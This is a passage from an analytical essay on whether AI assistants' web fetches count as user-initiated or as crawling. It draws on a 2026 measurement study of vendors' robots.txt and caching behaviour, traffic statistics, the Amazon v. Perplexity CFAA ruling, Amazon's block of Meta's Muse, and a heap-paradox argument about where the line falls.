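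Suppose the household pastes in the address of the energy office's rebate page. Twenty minutes later, a neighbour pastes the same address into the same assistant, and the vendor answers from the copy it made for the household. The vendor has then answered two people with one request to the energy office.

Search engines reuse their crawlers' copies in roughly this way, for anyone whose query matches. An assistant's store differs in that users' questions determine which pages go into it. But the household didn't ask the vendor to keep the page for anyone else. In the terms of agency law, storing a copy for strangers is neither necessary nor incidental to telling the household about its rebate.

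Sharing a fetched copy among several users doesn't by itself make a program a crawler. Networks have long used shared caches, which keep a page one user has opened and give the same copy to the next user who requests it. Google's Feedfetcher also makes one request for everyone who follows a feed. In both cases, each reader chose the page or feed. An AI vendor's store of fetched pages would look much more like a search index if the vendor also used it for people who asked an open question and never named the page.

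But shared caches are supposed to follow the Cache-Control header, which a site can send with each page to specify whether and for how long others may reuse a copy. A vendor that defends its stored pages as a shared cache should presumably follow it too.

### Tagged addresses and planted codes

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues tested what vendors do with the pages they fetch. They tested the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google offer to developers, and ten consumer apps: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat, Qwen, Meta AI, Perplexity and Copilot. The runs began between 15 September and 10 November 2026. The four researchers work at a university and weren't selling anything, but they had co-written a 2025 proposal to give publishers more control over how AI systems read their sites.

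The team set up two websites, one behind Cloudflare and one that clients reached directly, and logged every request. Each test page contained codes that nobody could guess, so a service that quoted a code correctly must have read the page. Each page's address also ended in a tag for the service being tested, which let the team attribute a page request even if the fetcher gave a false name.

To detect reuse, the researchers asked a service about one code on a page, waited, and then asked about another code on the same page. The first answer didn't contain the second code, so the service couldn't just repeat that answer. If it gave the right code and no new request had reached the server, it must have kept the page. The researchers ran most tests at least three times.

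| Search service | Median requests per question | Asked for robots.txt | Reused a page for another account | When a changed page reached answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | No | In every trial | From about 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | 1 | Yes | In every trial | After a day or more |
| xAI | 6 | No request that the team could attribute to it | In every trial | After a day or more |

Google is missing from the table because its tool often failed on the test sites. In the one reuse check that worked, the tool fetched the page again for every question, even when the questions came from the same account.

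xAI's six requests arrived at overlapping times, so they weren't retries after a failure. They carried the names of ordinary Mac browsers and came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. The team checked a random 100 of them by hand and traced 62 to internet or phone providers and 38 to hosting companies. To a site owner, one question to Grok could therefore look like half a dozen people with Macs.

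### What the robots.txt results rest on

Anthropic's Claude-User requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. It kept the file for 60 to 70 minutes, so a site owner who adds a rule may have to wait about an hour for it to take effect. Chen and colleagues saw no requests for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User.

The researchers infer that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt because they saw no requests for the file from either company's fetcher. They didn't observe either fetcher open a forbidden page, because robots.txt on both test sites allowed every crawler to access every page. When they tried other people's websites, they chose only those that admitted all four vendors' fetchers.

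The inference that OpenAI's fetcher doesn't follow robots.txt is fairly strong, because a fetcher can't follow rules it has never received, and OpenAI itself says the rules may not apply. Another OpenAI program could have passed the rules on, but nothing suggests that it did. The evidence on xAI is weaker. Its fetcher looks like a browser, and a request for robots.txt can't carry the team's tag, so the team couldn't have recognised such a request if the fetcher had made one. For Anthropic, the tests show that Claude-User reads the file, but not that it stays away from pages the file disallows.

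The results for the ten consumer apps were more mixed. One requested robots.txt before its first page, five didn't, and the evidence for two was unclear. The other two never fetched a page from the test sites.

Every controlled test also gave the service an exact address and told it to fetch the document. The medians in the table therefore apply only to pasted addresses and don't show how many pages an agent opens when it chooses for itself. For that number, Chen and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT and Claude by Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti (2026), in which one question could lead to 10 to 40 fetches.

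### Copies that answer strangers

The finding about other accounts bears most directly on the assumption that each page is fetched for one person. In every completed trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each answered a question from one account with a page they had fetched for another. The result was the same when the second customer was in another country or used a different model from the same vendor.

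Among the eight consumer apps in this test, ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat shared the page between two logins every time, and Grok did so in two of three runs. Gemini reused a page only for the same login, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched it again for every question. The test didn't include Perplexity, so it isn't evidence for or against that company's claim that it uses pages immediately without storing them.

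Chen and colleagues established that vendors share copies but could not determine how often. That depends on how many people ask about the same page, which only the vendors know. If nobody else asks about the household's rebate page, the fetch serves the household alone, whatever the vendor's storage policy. Fetching a news article on the morning it is published is more likely to serve other people too.

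The copies can be old. To measure their age, the team asked the services for numbers that only go up, such as the latest item number on Hacker News, a technology forum. Google's answers were nearly always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. When the team asked about 90 homepages that change often, Anthropic used a copy over an hour old for 65% of its answers and over a week old for 7%. The services didn't tell users any of this, although Anthropic reports the retrieval time to developers and lets them ask for a fresh copy.

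Sites had little control over how long the vendors kept a page. The team served pages under 19 different Cache-Control settings, and OpenAI and xAI treated them all alike. OpenAI fetched each page again after about half an hour, and xAI didn't fetch any of them again during the 80-minute test. Anthropic also ignored the header at first. From 17 October it fetched pages marked "no-store" again for every question, but it still reused pages marked "private", a setting that tells shared caches not to keep a copy. So these vendors can't easily rely on the comparison with a shared cache, because they mostly don't follow the rule for shared caches.

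After Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's tool fetched the new version but still answered about 60% of follow-up questions from the old one. These outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens than the updated ones, as though the model had never received the new page. The researchers guess that the tool answers from the copy it already holds and that the fetch updates that copy for next time, but they couldn't see inside the tool to check.

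If the guess is right, the fetch benefits whoever asks next, not the person whose question triggered it. It would then be more like a crawler's revisit that happens when a user asks a question than a fetch on that user's behalf.

### Whether caching counts in the vendors' favour

A vendor can fairly answer that sites ought to welcome shared copies. Suppose 1,000 households ask about heat pumps in one day, and each household's agent wants the same three pages from the energy office. Without sharing, the office's server would handle 3,000 requests. If all the households share copies that last 30 minutes, the vendor needs each page at most 48 times:

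```
3 pages × 48 half-hours = 144 requests
```

This assumes that vendors share pages an agent found by searching in the same way as pages whose address a user supplied, which nobody has tested. Still, the saving could be large. A rule that exempted only unshared fetches would give vendors a reason to send the other 2,856 requests, which no owner worried about load would want.

But a search engine's crawler also spares sites load by reusing what it fetches. One visit from Googlebot can serve every search that leads to the page until the next visit, and Google still has Googlebot obey robots.txt. Caching is good practice for both crawlers and user-initiated fetchers, so it doesn't show which kind a program is.

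Reusing the copy also disadvantages the owner in other ways. If the energy office corrects a wrong income limit at ten past nine, the neighbour may still get the old figure at twenty past. If the office instead starts refusing the fetcher, the neighbour still gets the page, because the office can refuse only new requests. A publisher that charges for each fetch is paid once, however many answers the vendor draws from the copy.

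One could judge the fetch separately from the stored copy. The household's request may well justify the nine o'clock visit, and nothing the vendor does later changes why that visit took place. Keeping the page for the neighbour would then need separate permission from the site. Cloudflare already offers its customers something similar. According to PPC Land, its strictest level of content use, called "immediate", lets a bot interact with a site but not store or reuse anything. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fetchers would not have qualified, given how they behaved in the tests.

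### What the traffic figures count

According to Cloudflare's review of the year, cited by Chen and colleagues, fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold on its network during 2025. Cloudflare sorts crawlers by purpose, so it presumably counts every ChatGPT-User request as user-triggered, whether a person pasted the link or the agent found it. The figure measures fetches, so it could rise because more people ask questions, because each question leads to more fetches, or both.

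The growth started from a small base. In a ranking in Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, ChatGPT-User rose from 0.1 to 0.9, while GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, reached 11.7. These are apparently percentages of crawler traffic, since the columns add up to nearly 100. At Fastly, a Cloudflare competitor, fetchers of this kind made up about a fifth of AI bot traffic by the middle of 2025. That doesn't conflict with Cloudflare's figure, because it is a share of AI bot traffic only.

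Other firms' figures differ still more. Fortune (2026) cites a finding by the cybersecurity company HUMAN Security that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year. HUMAN also reports that training crawlers make up a shrinking share of AI-driven traffic, while Cloudflare reports that training rose from 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. Both could be right, because the companies calculate shares of different totals and see traffic to different customers' sites.

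Cloudflare has an interest in these numbers because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and is building a market in which AI companies pay for content. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear present the growth of agent traffic as a reason for owners to want both the tools and the market, and some of their data come from a presentation to Cloudflare's investors. Cloudflare's interest probably affects which counts it publicises, though it doesn't make them wrong.

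This traffic is evidence about compliance with robots.txt only if someone compares it with the sites' rules. University researchers did that for scrapers in 2025. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, scrapers complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The research is useful mainly as history, because it concerned crawlers and predates Google-Agent.

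TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells a paywall for them, has more recent figures, for the first half of 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that on European sites, "about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers" reached addresses the sites had disallowed. As worded, this is a share of the fetchers TollBit could identify, not of their requests, the websites or users' questions. If TollBit had identified 40 fetchers, the figure would be 15% even if six of them had each opened only one disallowed page. PPC Land calls the figure a "bypass rate", which makes it easy to mistake for a share of requests.

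TollBit also reports bypasses as a share of sites. ChatGPT-User opened disallowed pages on close to half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it, and the same was true of Bytespider and Youbot. The three fetchers didn't necessarily respect the rule on the other sites, since perhaps no user's question led to a disallowed page there. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the fetcher's operator claims about its obligations. OpenAI would answer that its policy allows many of these visits, and TollBit's count can't settle that disagreement. The count also doesn't separate pages whose addresses users pasted in from those the agent picked.

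A low count of violations isn't necessarily a sign of good behaviour either. PPC Land points out that a fetcher can't break a rule if no site has written one that names it. Only 9% of the European sites disallow Claude-User, for example, compared with 26% of those in North America.

TollBit's sample is also skewed. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* puts it at 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. In that sample, bots ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. TollBit's cofounder and Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news-media association INMA, both suggested that bots might scrape European sites more heavily because AI companies need content in more languages. Piechota added that TollBit's mix of customers might also be a reason. Data from Cloudflare and from DataDome,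 a company that blocks bots, didn't show the same regional gap in scraping.

TollBit's earlier figures are shares of requests. TollBit (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters before. By the last quarter of the year the share was 30%, according to Digiday. The later 15% is measured in different units, so it doesn't show that the share fell by half. The rise to 30% may partly reflect site owners adding rules, because each new rule turns some existing traffic into bypasses.

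### Testing volume and reuse on the six cases

Early robots became a nuisance partly by swamping servers, so one possible test is volume. A fetch would count as user-initiated if the agent requests no more pages from a site than a person might open by hand. A reuse test would require the vendor to use the page only to answer the person who asked. In the table, the fan-out's 30 search results are on 30 different sites, and each link leads to another page on the same site.

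| Case | Requests one site might receive | Volume test | Reuse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted address | 1, or about 6 from a fetcher like xAI's | Passes | Fails with a vendor that shares copies |
| Named site | 3 | Passes | Depends on the vendor; not measured |
| Open question | 1 at each of two sites | Passes | Depends on the vendor; not measured |
| Fan-out | 3 at each of 30 sites | Passes at every site | Depends on the vendor; not measured |
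| Unattended long task | A few, or hundreds if the job centres on one site | Fails only where the agent's reading is concentrated | Depends on the vendor; not measured |
| Standing task | Up to 5 each morning | Passes every day, though one site could receive 1,825 requests in a year | Depends on the vendor; not measured |

Request volume is a poor guide to who chose the page. The fan-out passes on volume at every site, although the household picked none of its 90 pages. A link that someone pastes into Grok may bring the energy office twice as many requests as the whole fan-out.

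Under the reuse test, fetching an address the user pasted would not count as user-initiated with several vendors, although almost everyone would exempt that fetch. The result also depends on the product. A link pasted into DeepSeek would count, because DeepSeek fetched the page afresh each time, but the same link pasted into ChatGPT would not. This makes the test an odd way to classify what users ask for. It makes more sense as a condition on vendors, under which a company that wants its fetcher treated like a person's browser should use the page only for the person who asked.

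Site owners could apply the volume test only roughly. If the energy office's log contains 90 requests from ChatGPT-User within an hour, 90 people may each have pasted in a link, or one agent may have read the whole rebates section. The requests come from OpenAI's servers either way. A run of requests that follows one page's links within seconds would suggest an agent, but an owner can't tell from a single request for an installer's price list whether an agent found the page without the user's help. Chen and colleagues could match requests to questions only because they had written both the question and the address. An ordinary site owner doesn't write the question or the tag, and reused copies don't appear in the log.

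The load on a site also depends on which pages visitors request, not only on how many. Wikimedia found that bots made about 35% of page views but over 65% of the most resource-intensive requests, because bots favour rarely read pages that its regional servers don't hold. One visit to an obscure page can use more resources than several to a popular one.

A site owner concerned mainly about load can limit requests without knowing who chose the pages, but asking clients to wait doesn't work very well. An overloaded server can use the HTTP header Retry-After to specify how long clients should wait. When the test sites set this to ten seconds, no service waited and then tried again. OpenAI retried too early after one kind of error and gave up after another, Anthropic gave up after both, and xAI sent its usual overlapping requests.

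Chen and colleagues propose that agents add their own header to mark each request as essential to the answer or merely exploratory. A busy server could then handle the essential requests first. The header wouldn't show whether the user or the agent chose the page, since the answer may depend on a page the agent chose. The site would also have to trust the vendor to label requests accurately.

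## Who is accessing the site in United States law

A site owner who can't keep an AI agent away might sue, and the obvious statute to use is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. It prohibits obtaining information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or by going beyond the access one has. The government can prosecute offenders, and a company can sue if its losses come to at least $5,000 in a year.

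The CFAA applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" the computer, so when an agent opens a page for a household, a court has to decide whether the household or the vendor accessed it. On 4 August 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on this question. It found that the user was probably accessing Amazon's site, mainly because the user's own browser made the requests. The vendors define a user-initiated fetch by what triggered it, so their definition and the court's reasoning can give opposite answers for the same page.

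### Entering a computer, with and without permission

In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted "access" as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Someone who is allowed to enter that part doesn't violate the CFAA by using the information there for an improper purpose.

In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a company acted on Facebook on behalf of Facebook's users. According to the law firm Jones Day's briefing *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their credentials. If the third party continues after a cease-and-desist letter, its access is unauthorized. The users' authorization for Power Ventures to act for them did not replace Facebook's permission.

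Most pages in the heat-pump example are open to everyone, and the CFAA gives their owners much less protection. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that in hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022) the Ninth Circuit held that scraping publicly available data isn't access "without authorization". But a lower court later found that hiQ's scraping and fake profiles breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

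### Amazon's suit and the March injunction

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's machine, much like Chrome. It has an optional AI agent, which the courts call the Assistant. When a shopper asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, the browser loads an Amazon page, and the Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction on how to navigate the site, which the Assistant carries out in the browser.

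Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises the complaint, in which Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released within 24 hours a version of Comet that evaded the barrier. Perplexity also declined to identify the Assistant in Comet's User-Agent header, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

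In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of endangering customers' data and making shopping worse. For example, Comet didn't offer customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery. Four days later, Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of the store during the case. She thought the question was close. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorized the access, whether or not its customers had. This reasoning closely follows Power Ventures and matches the example of the shop that admits customers but not their assistants.

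PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the judge refused Perplexity's request for a $1 billion bond to cover its losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. But the injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold within about a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Comet's users could go on shopping with the Assistant.

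### The briefs for user-directed tools, and Amazon's reply

Several organisations filed briefs as friends of the court, outsiders who offer arguments in a case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and two others. They mainly argued on technical grounds that the CFAA requires access, that users operate the Assistant, and that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court later quoted the brief on the last point.

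The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute were more concerned about other people who use software on websites, and argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that Amazon's interpretation would chill journalism and research. Reporters and researchers also use software to collect information from companies that don't want them to, so a rule that treats the toolmaker as a hacker could affect much more than shopping. Trade associations for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs.

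Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were hardly passive, since they sent the Assistant its instructions for acting inside customers' accounts. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon compared the users to intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon.com. A shopper who asks for a cheap kettle has chosen neither the search terms nor the clicks, so it seems a little artificial to say that Perplexity stays off the site because its instructions pass through the shopper's laptop.

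But according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, Amazon's own expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". Amazon therefore had to argue that a company can access a computer without contacting it directly.

### Why the Ninth Circuit reversed

The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument and vacated the injunction. According to the law firm WSGR, the court first found that only the browser, not Perplexity itself, communicates directly with Amazon's servers. It then considered whether Perplexity accesses the servers by using the Assistant as a tool, and found that the user accesses them with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's computers.

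The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because the statute covers persons. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That leaves open whether Perplexity or the shopper accessed Amazon. The definition the court cited includes companies, so Perplexity could still be the person in question, and both use the tool in some sense. They differed in that the shopper's browser connected to Amazon, while Perplexity's servers communicated only with the shopper's computer.

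The Ninth Circuit said that its earlier decision in Power Ventures was mostly about authorization and offered little analysis of access. In Meta v. BrandTotal, a district court had found that a browser extension didn't access Meta's servers because it passively collected data already sent to users. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the Assistant does more than that, but Perplexity's servers still never contact Amazon's.

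The rule of lenity also supported the result. Under that rule, courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes against liability, and the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a civil one. The court worried that if Perplexity were the one accessing the site unlawfully, its users might be criminally liable for letting it in. It doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using an AI-assisted browser.

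Amazon's claim under the California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but the court still asked who accesses the computer or causes the access, and again concluded that it was the user. In deciding on the injunction, the court also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the court thought shoppers who had a worse experience with the Assistant would blame it, since they had chosen to use it.

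ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the appeal court focused on who was accessing the site rather than on whether Perplexity had authorization. If the shopper is accessing Amazon, the court doesn't need to ask whether Perplexity had permission. The court therefore didn't decide that a customer's consent can replace Amazon's, so the ruling doesn't support premise 4 of the vendors' argument, that software inherits its user's standing with a site. It gives premise 3 somewhat more support, because the court attributed the access to the user even though Perplexity's servers picked many of the steps.

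### What the court left open

The court limited its ruling to the meaning of access under the CFAA and to the Assistant's use of Amazon.com on the evidence before it. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, it declined to decide whether, on other facts, Perplexity might have enough control over the Assistant to be entering Amazon's servers itself. It did not say how much control would be enough. Ropes & Gray says the analysis may shift as agents act with less direction from users.

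The other major gap concerns products whose servers contact the site directly, because the court relied heavily on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The vendor of such a product wouldn't necessarily lose. A court might still find that the user accesses the site through the vendor's server, but it would need reasons beyond those given for Comet.

The court also did not address tort claims, such as trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here a server). It wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

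Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's post on his blog, compares the case with Ticketmaster v. RMG (2007). As he interprets the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own network addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman suggests that a provider who does enough for its users may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one who acts. One guess is that such a line lies at relaying requests, as RMG did, because this put the company between its customers and the site.

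### The case since August

Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. On 10 September the court refused, and none of its judges had asked for a vote on the request.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The disputed statement was presumably that those servers never contact Amazon's, since so much of the appeal depended on it. If Amazon could prove direct contact, the ruling would lose its main factual basis.

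At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim could avoid the difficulty about tools and persons, because a company acts through its employees. On 1 December, Eslinger reported that the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

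The iPhone and iPad version may contact Amazon from Perplexity's servers, and these claims may have survived for that reason, but both points are guesses. Constantin describes the amended complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law, and a contract claim needn't depend on which computer sent the request. Surviving a motion to dismiss also means only that Amazon's allegations, if true, would support a claim. The court has not yet found that they are true.

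### The court's reasoning on the six cases

The Ninth Circuit considered only one browser's shopping assistant, but its reasoning can be tentatively applied to the household's requests. The table assumes that the fetches are live. "Open" means that the vendor contacts the site directly, so the ruling doesn't protect the vendor.

| Case | Who picked the page | Agent works in the household's own browser | Vendor's server makes the request |
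|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted address | Household | Household accesses the site | Open |
| Named site | Agent, on a site the household named | Household accesses the site | Open |
| Open question | Agent | Household accesses the site | Open |
| Fan-out | Agent, for all 90 pages | Household, unless the vendor's control over the agent changes the answer | Open |
| Unattended long task | Lead agent and subagents | Probably the household, with more doubt about control | Open, and the household directs little of it |
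| Standing task | Agent, afresh each morning | Uncertain if the vendor's schedule starts the browser | Open, and hardest to attribute to the household |

The answer depends much more on which computer sends the request (the column) than on who chose the page (the row). Suppose the household pastes the energy office's address into ChatGPT, and OpenAI's server fetches the page as ChatGPT-User. By the vendors' definition, this is the clearest case of a user-initiated fetch. But under the court's reasoning, OpenAI has contacted the site itself, which Perplexity avoided doing. If an agent in the household's own Chrome opens all 90 pages of the fan-out, the household is probably accessing every site, even though it chose none of the pages.

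For public pages, OpenAI's weaker position may make little practical difference. Even if OpenAI is accessing the energy office's site, hiQ suggests that reading a public page isn't access without authorization. One request would also almost certainly cost the energy office less than $5,000.

Where the browser runs matters more when the agent has to log in. To draft the rebate applications, the agent might have to sign in to the household's account with the energy office. If it does so in ChatGPT's cloud browser and continues after the office has told OpenAI to stop, the facts resemble Power Ventures more than Comet. If it does the same work in the household's own browser, the facts resemble Comet.

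The ruling therefore gives vendors a reason to move agents into their users' browsers. WSGR advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools use. An agent in someone's everyday browser is harder for a site to recognise than ChatGPT's cloud browser, so site owners may have the least legal protection against the agents that are hardest to detect.

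### Who makes the copy

Copyright law has a similar problem in deciding which of two parties acted. In Cartoon Network v. CSC, usually called the Cablevision case, the cable company Cablevision offered a remote video recording service. Cablevision ran the system, but the court held that its customers made the stored copies because they pressed the button. Goldman uses the case to ask his students whether browsing the web infringes copyright and, if so, who the infringer is.

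Applied to agents, this approach gives more support to treating the fetch of a pasted link as user-initiated. The household chose the page and gave the command, which is roughly like pressing "record", even if the vendor's equipment made the copy. With the fan-out, the household gave one command and the agent chose 90 pages, as though a customer had asked for something good to watch and the recorder had picked the programmes. One could still say that the customer started the recording, but this is much less like pressing "record".

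The two cases therefore suggest different tests. If courts asked who gave the command to fetch a particular page, the vendor would have a stronger case when the user pasted the link, wherever the fetch came from. If they focused on whose computer connects to the site, the vendor would have a stronger case when the agent runs in the user's browser, even if the agent chooses the pages itself.

A court could consistently find that OpenAI accessed the energy office's server and that the household made the copy, because entering a computer and copying a page are different acts under different statutes. It would have more trouble finding that the household made a copy that the vendor keeps for other customers, since nobody in the household gave a command for that.

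### Amazon's block of Muse

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can shop for its users, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon began seeing a notice: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use." It also said that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions.

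The shopper accepted Amazon's terms when opening an account. Meta isn't a party to that agreement, but Amazon's complaints are about Meta. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta answers that the credentials stay in secure storage and that Muse can't see them. Search Engine Journal found no published evidence for Amazon's claim and no independent check of Meta's.

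Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. It has its own shopping agent, and it earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, much of which depends on people looking at its pages. An Amazon spokesperson argued that outside services that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

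Muse would be a good test of what the Ninth Circuit left open. It drives a Chromium browser on a cloud machine that Meta calls "your own dedicated computer". Muse resembles Comet if that machine counts as the user's, but if it counts as Meta's, Meta may be contacting Amazon directly. How much control Meta and the user each have over the machine might settle whose it is, but Meta's label can't.

Robots.txt was little use to Amazon here. On 22 September, Amazon's file barred 99 named agents from the whole site, including Meta-ExternalFetcher, but Meta's crawler documentation gave no name for Muse that Amazon could have listed. An agent that followed the rules for unnamed agents (the asterisk group) could still have compared products, because those rules leave product pages open. It couldn't have used the cart or signed in, which a shopping agent eventually has to do.

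A ban in the terms of service works best against customers with accounts. The household has no account with most of the 30 sites its agent visits, and it may never see the terms of a site that only the agent visits. A site could argue that the agent's visit counts as the household's own, so the terms bind the household, but this would make people responsible for conditions on pages they didn't know their agent had opened. Goldman worries that ordinary users would face a confusing mass of such terms. He also sees the case for supporting a site owner who has clearly refused access, and he doesn't expect an easy answer.

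To block an agent, a site must also be able to recognise it. Amazon evidently could tell Muse's sessions from other customers', but it hasn't explained how, so a smaller site can't simply copy its method.

### What the ruling means for robots.txt

The Ninth Circuit interpreted two computer-access statutes. It didn't decide whether robots.txt applies to an agent's fetches, and its ruling on access doesn't apply to robots.txt, because that file doesn't authorize access. A fetch can be lawful under the CFAA even if the site's owner asked automated clients not to make it.

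Vendors may well defend their exemption by quoting the court's finding that the user accesses the site. That finding doesn't fit ChatGPT-User, whose requests come from OpenAI's servers. It fits an agent in the user's own browser better, but even there it doesn't establish whether the fetching is automatic. Someone who runs Wget recursively on a laptop is plainly the person accessing the site, but Wget still checks robots.txt before it downloads the second page.

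## Whether the line between crawler and user agent collapses

A recursive Wget download has a person behind it but looks much like a crawl. Cases like this invite a more radical argument, that there is no longer any line between a crawler and a user agent in the everyday sense of a browser. Applied to the household's six heat-pump requests, it goes as follows:

1. When the household pastes in the address of the rebate page, the fetch is the user's own.
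2. Each later case differs only slightly from the one before it.
3. A slight difference can't turn a user's fetch into a crawler's.
4. Therefore the standing task's fetches are the user's own too.

A site owner can make the same argument in reverse. A search that a timer starts every morning is a crawler's work, and no slight difference can turn a crawler's fetch into a user's, so fetching a pasted address is a crawler's work too. The argument therefore implies that either all the fetches are the user's or none are.

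### Small steps and vague boundaries

Philosophers call this kind of argument the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain must be a heap too. Nobody accepts that conclusion, and the claim people usually reject is that a small step never makes a difference. The same claim is the weak point here. The forward and backward arguments both depend on it and reach opposite conclusions, so anyone who thinks that fetching the pasted address is the user's act but the 200th morning's search isn't has to reject it.

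Two things can differ even when the boundary between them is vague. No particular minute turns evening into night, but a town still has to decide when to switch on its street lights. Choosing a somewhat arbitrary time is much better than leaving the lights on all day because no minute is special.

The second step is also doubtful, because some of the differences between the six cases are large. The user supplies the page when pasting an address but not when naming a site, and people wait for the answer during fan-out but not during an unattended task. The steps are small only if we add cases in between. The household could paste the address, or ask for "the current rebate form on the energy office's website", or "the energy office's page about rebates", or "a good page about rebates". Somewhere along that series, the agent starts choosing the page instead of the household. There is no sharp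 boundary where this happens, but the first and last requests are plainly different.

### Features that no longer come together

A better argument for collapse doesn't depend on small steps. When Koster distinguished robots from browsers in 1996, a browser had a human operator, a human choosing each page, a human pace and a human reader. Crawlers generally had none of these. It hardly mattered which feature defined a browser, since a program with one of them nearly always had the others. Agents separate them:

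| Request | Person operates the program | Person chose the page | Human pace | Person reads the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser in 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search engine's crawler | No | No | Usually not | No |
| Pasted address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often only a summary |
| Fan-out | Starts it | No | No | Reads one answer based on 90 pages |
| Daily check of a page the user named | No | Yes | Yes | Only hears of changes |
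| Agent in the user's browser, with approval of each page | Yes | Partly | Roughly | Perhaps, on the screen |

The rows no longer fall into two groups or along a single scale from browser to crawler, because choosing a page and being present when it is fetched don't always go together. A person may choose a page for a daily check that then runs with no one operating it. When an agent fans out to many pages, someone may watch without having chosen any of them.

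Site owners also care about different features of a fetch. The owner of a small server mostly cares about pace, since the server can easily handle one automated visit a day. A newspaper funded by advertising needs people to read its pages, and it loses a reader even when somebody pastes in a link and asks for a summary. "User-initiated" means that somebody asked for something, which no longer implies that requests will come at a human pace or that a person will read the page, as it once did.

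This version of the argument weakens the distinction more, but doesn't eliminate it. The labels "crawler" and "user agent" still fit GPTBot, which has none of the four features, and a person clicking through search results, who has all of them. They predict little about the cases in between, so a rule for agents has to specify which feature it depends on.

### Four ways to redraw the line

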